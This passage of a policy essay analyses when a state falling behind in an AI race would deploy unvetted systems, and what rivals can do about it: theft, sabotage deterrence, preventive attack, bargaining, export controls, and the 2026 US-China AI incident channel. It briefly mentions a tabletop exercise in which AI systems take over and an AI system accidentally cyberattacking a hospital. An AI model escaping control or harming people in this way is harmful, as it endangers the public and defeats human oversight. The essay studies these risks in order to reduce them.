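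The distance between rivals mattered as well as their rank. When the rival just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away, lifters announced 1.2 kilograms more than usual. In the opposite situation, they announced 1.2 kilograms less. A rational lifter would do the same, because he has more to gain from a successful lift when the rival ahead is close and more to lose from a failure when the rival behind is close.

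Prospect theory could also explain why lifters take more risk just after dropping out of the medals. It is harder to reconcile with the behavior of those in eighteenth place, who are losing badly but take no more risk than the leader. They may never have expected a medal, and so would not feel its absence as a loss. But nobody can observe a lifter's reference point, and if researchers can assume a different one for each result, the theory is hard to prove wrong.

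The leaders also performed worse. A lifter attempting the same weight was at least 10 per cent more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first. Genakos and Pagliero think pressure is the most likely cause, since the gap remained after they accounted for tiredness. Engineers in a leading state might also make more mistakes when they are close to winning, although testing an AI system is very different from lifting weights.

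Results from other contests are mixed. Fernández Domingos and Han's review of earlier laboratory contests reports that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize, but that the effect varies with the rules and the people. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* studied professional teams that met in two stages. Its results did not support the theoretical prediction that a team behind after the first stage will take more risk in the second because it has nothing to lose.

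Fund managers resemble political leaders more closely than athletes do, because they take risks with other people's money. Genakos and Pagliero cite two studies from the 1990s in which mutual funds that were doing relatively badly by the middle of the year then made their returns more volatile. Funds attract new customers by outperforming other funds, so a manager who is behind can gain a lot if a risky bet succeeds, while his clients bear most of the loss if it fails. Downs and Rocke saw the same agency problem in war.

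### Role-play exercises

In a role-play exercise, players can bargain, make threats and change their plans, none of which was possible in the experiment with Safe and Unsafe moves. Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about an AI race, typically has four teams, which play AI companies and governments such as those of China and the United States.

According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that the companies generally end up racing. They stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leading side from deploying a radically powerful system.

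These governments are fighting a preventive war rather than gambling for resurrection. An experiment that offers only Safe and Unsafe moves leaves out that option, and could overstate how often a trailing side would cut corners.

The game cannot show how often a real government would attack. The developers say only that attacks happen "sometimes", and they drew their conclusions from watching games rather than from a controlled comparison. The rules also affect what players do, since more teams will order a strike on a data centre if the organisers decide that such strikes usually work. Players may also do what they think a government in a story about AI would do, and they face no real consequences for starting a war.

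The outcome of an exercise can depend as much on the roles as on the rules. In one session of another tabletop exercise, from AI Futures, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another session, China was the unusually competent and worried government, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. It had much less leverage than the United States, and the AI systems won easily. Two sessions are far too few to show that a careful trailing state would fail, and different players might have succeeded.

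Exercises like these are better for finding options that planners have overlooked than for predicting which option a leader would choose. They are particularly weak evidence about gambling for resurrection, because players whose country loses don't face losing their jobs or going to prison, as a real leader might.

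## Other courses open to a trailing state, and how rivals can change its choice

In Intelligence Rising, some governments that were falling behind attacked the leading side instead of rushing to deploy their own systems. A real government would also have other choices, and no reason to gamble if one of them were better. So far, the decision rule has mostly compared the gamble with finishing the safety checks and probably losing, which can make the gamble look better than it is.

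To compare the gamble with another course, a government can work out the expected loss from each. In the running example, where e is 0.3 and rushing raises the country's chance of winning from 5 to 25 per cent, its expected loss would be 0.225 even if rushing added no danger. If L is the expected loss from its best alternative:

acceptable added risk = (L − 0.225) ÷ 0.7

If the state finishes its checks and does nothing else, its expected loss, L, is 0.285, which gives the earlier limit of 8.6 per cent. An alternative with an expected loss of 0.25 lowers the limit to 3.6 per cent, and one with an expected loss below 0.225 is better than even a perfectly safe rush. For a leader with e at 0.7, the limit is (L − 0.525) ÷ 0.3, where L is his own expected loss. An alternative that reduces the country's expected loss may do little to reduce his.

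### Copying or stealing the leading state's work

A trailing state can learn from its rival's published research, train its own system on the outputs of the rival's system, or steal the system itself. Theft costs much less than original research, but it requires skilled spies or hackers and enough chips to run the stolen system. The rival may already have tested that system, although the thieves would probably not get the rival's monitoring tools or its engineers' experience.

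Suppose theft would raise the state's chance of winning from 5 to 15 per cent and add one percentage point of risk. The country's expected loss would then be 0.262, so it should rush instead only if rushing adds less than 5.3 per cent risk. The most risk the endangered leader would accept from rushing would fall from 47 to 24 per cent.

A leader who fears for his position is likely to find stealing a rival's system attractive, because he can order the theft in secret without admitting that his country is behind. But the rival keeps working on its next system, so theft alone is unlikely to put his country in first place. The leader might then use the stolen system without checks, which would make the theft part of the gamble.

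How well the leading state guards its work therefore affects what its rival does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends protecting advanced systems against well-financed terrorist groups, but not to the much higher standard needed to keep out the most capable states. If the leading state took this advice, its rival could still steal its work, a less dangerous way to keep up. Perfect security would prevent theft, giving the rival more reason to gamble or use force.

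### Sabotage and the threat of it

The trailing state could also slow its rival down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do this, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no major power can safely let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to other states. Other states therefore have good reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a government that expects them to do so may decide not to start.

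A trailing state that relies on this threat does not have to use an unvetted system. The threat might hold the leading state back or persuade it to admit inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could begin such a standoff without a treaty, because large AI projects are hard to protect. Building a data centre deep underground, for example, could take three to five times as long, and a rival could interfere during construction.

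The leading state can make the same threat of sabotage against a trailing state that rushes, but sabotage deters a gamble only if it does harm beyond stopping the rushed system. If it stopped the system half the time, before the system had done anything, it would halve both the danger and the gain, so the gamble would be worth taking in exactly the same cases as before. Suppose each successful attack also does the trailing state 0.05 of further harm, perhaps by ruining data centres. The country's limit then falls from 8.6 to 1.4 per cent, but the endangered leader's falls only from 47 to 30 per cent, because he fears defeat much more than the loss of data centres.

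The case for sabotage depends on how much power superintelligence would bring. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination as the first step in the argument. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the losing state, that state has much less reason to risk retaliation by attacking its rival's project.

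States may also attack the wrong projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China cannot watch each other's work closely enough, so either could miss a real advance or mistake normal activity for a threat. Suppose 10 of 200 large AI projects are real attempts at dominance, and intelligence agencies identify 8 of them. If the agencies also mistake 10% of the 190 harmless projects for threats, 19 of the 27 threats they report will be false alarms.

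In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the strategy's threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because trying to dominate others through superintelligence can itself be an act of war. The reply is persuasive if the leading state is trying to dominate. But a government whose data centre has been attacked is unlikely to accept that its rival acted in self-defence, and it may retaliate.

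Researchers also disagree about whether states should make their AI projects harder to disrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, so that each can still stop the other. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972 to limit missile defences. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. This should make an attack less likely, but it also leaves a trailing state with one fewer alternative to gambling. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, which could give the trailing state something in return for losing that option.

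A leader afraid of losing his position may well prefer sabotage to a gamble. He can keep it secret, and delaying the rival by a year or two might keep him in power past the next election or party congress. Sabotage would appeal to him less if he expected the rival to trace the attack to him.

### Preventive attack

An open military attack might stop a rival that covert sabotage could not, but the rival might respond with nuclear weapons. The attacker would need to know what to destroy, and to believe that destroying it would delay the rival long enough to matter. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what makes such attacks more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, which discussed a later version of their work, the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

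Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would attack now. Superintelligence does not yet exist, a strike might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They think the danger would be much greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

A trailing state could also attack its rival's chip supply instead of its data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a Chinese invasion would damage the West's AI development much more than China's. They want Western countries to build chip factories at home. These factories would reduce what China could gain from a war over Taiwan, though they would also help the United States keep its lead.

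Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways the leading state can avert an attack. It can protect its projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rewards that make peace more attractive. Retaliation is hard to threaten when nobody can prove who was responsible, as with covert sabotage, but it would be clear who had launched a missile strike on a data centre.

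An attack is less appealing to a leader who wants to save himself, because everyone would know that he ordered it. He might face retaliation within hours, whereas an unvetted AI system could appear to work well for years. Unless he was sure of a quick victory, he would probably choose the AI gamble over a war.

### Negotiating while there is something to trade

A trailing state can usually get better terms before it falls far behind. Suppose its chance of winning without a rush is 30 per cent this year and will be 5 per cent next year. At e = 0.3, its expected loss from staying in the race is 0.21 this year and will be 0.285 next year, so it should refuse a settlement that means a loss of 0.25 this year but accept the same one next year. The leading state may therefore prefer to wait, unless it fears that its rival will act recklessly in the meantime.

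China has things to trade besides AI. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report from Greece, the US and Chinese governments are still working on American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals. A trailing state can also promise to vet its own systems and let outsiders check. The leading state would value this because it too would suffer if an unvetted system caused a catastrophe.

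Checking such a promise would be difficult. In the same volume as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on standards, such as distinctive hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of markets. But an inspector who could recognise a military system still would not know from that whether anyone had tested it properly.

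A trailing state might also break its promise later. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor than a few enormous data centres.

A leader who fears for his position will judge a settlement by how it affects him. Suppose the country would lose only 0.15 by settling, but voters would remove him for signing and he would suffer as much as after a defeat. His loss would be 0.7, compared with 0.585 if he rushed with an added risk of 20 per cent, so he would refuse. To get his agreement, the leading state may have to give him a concession he can show at home. Khrushchev had no such concession to show in 1962, because the Americans kept secret their promise to remove their missiles from Turkey.

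### Coming second and catching up later

A state can also accept second place and try to use AI better than its rival. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, distinguishes the sprint to build advanced AI from the marathon of using it. He expects accidents and misuse to reduce AI's benefits, and argues that a country that adopts AI later but handles these problems better could eventually overtake the winner of the sprint.

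Suppose the first country gains 10 a year from advanced AI but loses 4 to accidents, for a net gain of 6. The second starts two years later and also gains 10 a year, but it has better safeguards and loses only 2, for a net gain of 8. It catches up eight years after the first country started, when each has a total net gain of 48.

Jackson expects frequent accidents for several reasons. One comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Many organisations are now adding AI agents to such systems. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature way of governing AI agents.

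A state that plans to follow later needs reliable power grids and other services, people who can repair them, and a rival that leaves it alone. Jackson's argument covers futures in which AI brings large benefits and serious but survivable damage. A country cannot catch up if the winner conquers it or the winner's system kills everyone. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, argues that AI competition has no finish line. If so, a state that is behind today has lost much less than talk of a race implies.

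An elected president has little personal reason to wait eight years, because he would take the blame for coming second and a successor would get the credit for catching up. A party leader who expects to stay in power for decades can be more patient, provided his colleagues don't remove him before the state catches up.

### Reducing what the trailing state would lose

The leading state can also make defeat less frightening. If it offered the endangered leader a safe exit that cut his chance of execution from 60 to 20 per cent, and he still scored an unhappy retirement at 0.25, his e would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25). The added risk he would accept for a 20-point gain in the chance of winning would drop from 47 to 13 per cent.

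Sharing the benefits of AI would help the country more than the leader. If it lowered the country's e from 0.3 to 0.2, the country's limit would fall from 8.6 to 5 per cent, but the limit for a completely selfish leader who still expected to be executed would stay at 47 per cent. A guarantee against invasion could help both, though it would not protect the leader from his own courts or generals.

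Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the standoff they describe will eventually give way to a slow, jointly supervised effort to build superintelligence, with the benefits divided by negotiation. They also want states to be as cautious as Compton, who set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Sharing the benefits is very unlikely to make states that cautious on its own. A state that could raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points would set its limit that low only if it considered defeat about 15 millionths as bad as catastrophe.

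A trailing state may also doubt that a dominant rival would keep its promises. If the endangered leader saw only an even chance that the rival would honour the safe exit, his e would be 0.55 instead of 0.4, and his limit would be 24 per cent. He would have reason to be sceptical, because Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO air strikes.

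The leading state could answer this doubt by handing over some of the benefits in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving each citizen a share of computing power that only they can activate, so that a government cannot later take the benefit away. The proposal is meant for people who lose their jobs to AI, but one state could make a similar arrangement with another. However, a share large enough to reassure the trailing state might also be large enough to help it race.

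Concessions may also reward states for threatening to act recklessly. A government that gets better terms by seeming ready to gamble has a reason to boast about untested systems and fire its cautious scientists. Even if it is bluffing at first, it becomes more dangerous once those scientists are gone. The leading state could reduce this incentive by offering the same terms to any rival that accepts inspections, before anyone makes a threat. But if a rival then threatened to gamble unless it got more, the leading state might find it hard to refuse.

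### Making it harder to catch up

Export controls on chips, or a faster research programme in the leading state, can reduce what a trailing state gains by rushing. They can also make defeat look worse. The table applies the decision rule to the endangered leader:

| What changes | Gain in the chance of winning | Cost of defeat (e) | Acceptable added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 points | 0.7 | 47% |
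| Controls halve the gain | 10 points | 0.7 | 23% |
| Controls halve the gain, but he fears defeat more | 10 points | 0.85 | 57% |
| Controls halve the gain, and guarantees make defeat less frightening | 10 points | 0.4 | 6.7% |

If controls halve the gain, they still make him less willing to gamble unless they also push his e above about 0.82. A country whose e starts at 0.3 is easier to provoke, because its limit rises above the original 8.6 per cent once e passes about 0.46. That could happen if its government came to see the controls as the first step towards subduing it. If controls removed any chance of catching up, the country would have nothing to gamble for, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues when a state's technology is too weak.

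Controls take time to have their full effect. A state that expects to lose its supply of chips in a year may rush now, while it still has a chance. Announcing controls long before enforcing them therefore gives a trailing state the strongest reason to hurry.

Export controls have purposes besides holding back China. Hendrycks and colleagues want sellers to record where every advanced chip goes, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Tracking chips while still letting China buy them could serve that purpose without making China's leaders more desperate. It could also make a later agreement on AI easier to check.

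### Faster safety tests and better evidence of danger

The leading state could instead share methods that make vetting quicker. Suppose a vetted system would now give the trailing state a 20 per cent chance of winning instead of 5, while an unvetted one would still give it 25. Skipping the checks would then raise its chance of winning by only 5 points. The highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting falls to 2.1 per cent for the country and 12 per cent for the endangered leader, even though both fear defeat as much as before.

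Rendall and colleagues point to a Cold War precedent for sharing safety methods with a rival, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each side was safer if the other kept control of its arsenal. Likewise, no state today gains from a rival's loss of control over AI. They add that sharing safety methods would signal a wish to avoid a race, and suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as a first step.

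Sharing a method that makes an unvetted system only somewhat safer could raise the risk of catastrophe through risk compensation. The endangered leader would refuse a system with a 60 per cent risk, but he would use it if shared methods cut the risk to 40 per cent. The leading state might therefore do better to share faster tests before partial repairs. Some safety methods also make a system more useful by making it follow instructions more reliably, and a government may hesitate to give such methods to a rival.

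Evidence of danger changes a government's estimate of the risk, but not how much risk it will accept. The trailing state may not believe warnings from the leading state, which would benefit if its rival slowed down. Results that the trailing state's own scientists can reproduce would be harder to dismiss, and would help ministers or generals who wanted to block a reckless order.

But evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. Suppose a government thinks a rushed system would add a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. At e = 0.3 and a gain of 20 points, it holds back. Its scientists then persuade it that AI is more powerful than it had believed, and it raises its estimate of the risk to 15 per cent. But it also fears defeat more, so its e rises to 0.5 and its limit rises to 20 per cent, and it goes ahead. Import AI describes a similar dilemma, in which telling leaders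 how much powerful AI could change the world might make them more willing to launch a preventive attack. Scientists might reduce the problem by explaining how nuclear weapons or other defences would still protect a country that came second.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The dialogue that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 gives the two governments a chance to try some of these measures. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' statements, which provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits by November. The statements set no start date for the incident channel. InfoCom points out that they also don't specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

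The AI agreement was part of a wider bargain that included a $30 billion arrangement to reduce tariffs, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The two countries had already agreed to extend their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November. A trade dispute could therefore disrupt the AI talks, but the wider bargain also gives each side something to lose by walking out.

On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said the two countries had begun the work and were establishing the channel, and he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This exchange is the part of the dialogue most relevant to a gamble, because better methods could make vetting faster. Tests that engineers could run would help much more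 than a list of general principles.

So far, the dialogue does little to make defeat less damaging. Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Experts quoted in the same report don't expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He adds that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A trailing state also has the most to gain by rushing when it is that close.

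The incident channel could still stop an accident from turning into a conflict. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an AI system that accidentally launches a cyberattack and shuts down a hospital. Without a quick explanation, the victim might mistake the attack for deliberate sabotage and retaliate. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

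The channel can't work unless each government learns about accidents at its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

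Even then, a trailing state might prefer to stay silent. Reporting an accident could reveal to the rival what its systems can do, that it had skipped its checks, and that its programme was in trouble. A leader who has hidden how far behind the country is would have a personal reason to hide the accident too. He might report it only if he expected the rival to find out anyway, or feared that the rival would mistake it for an attack. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.
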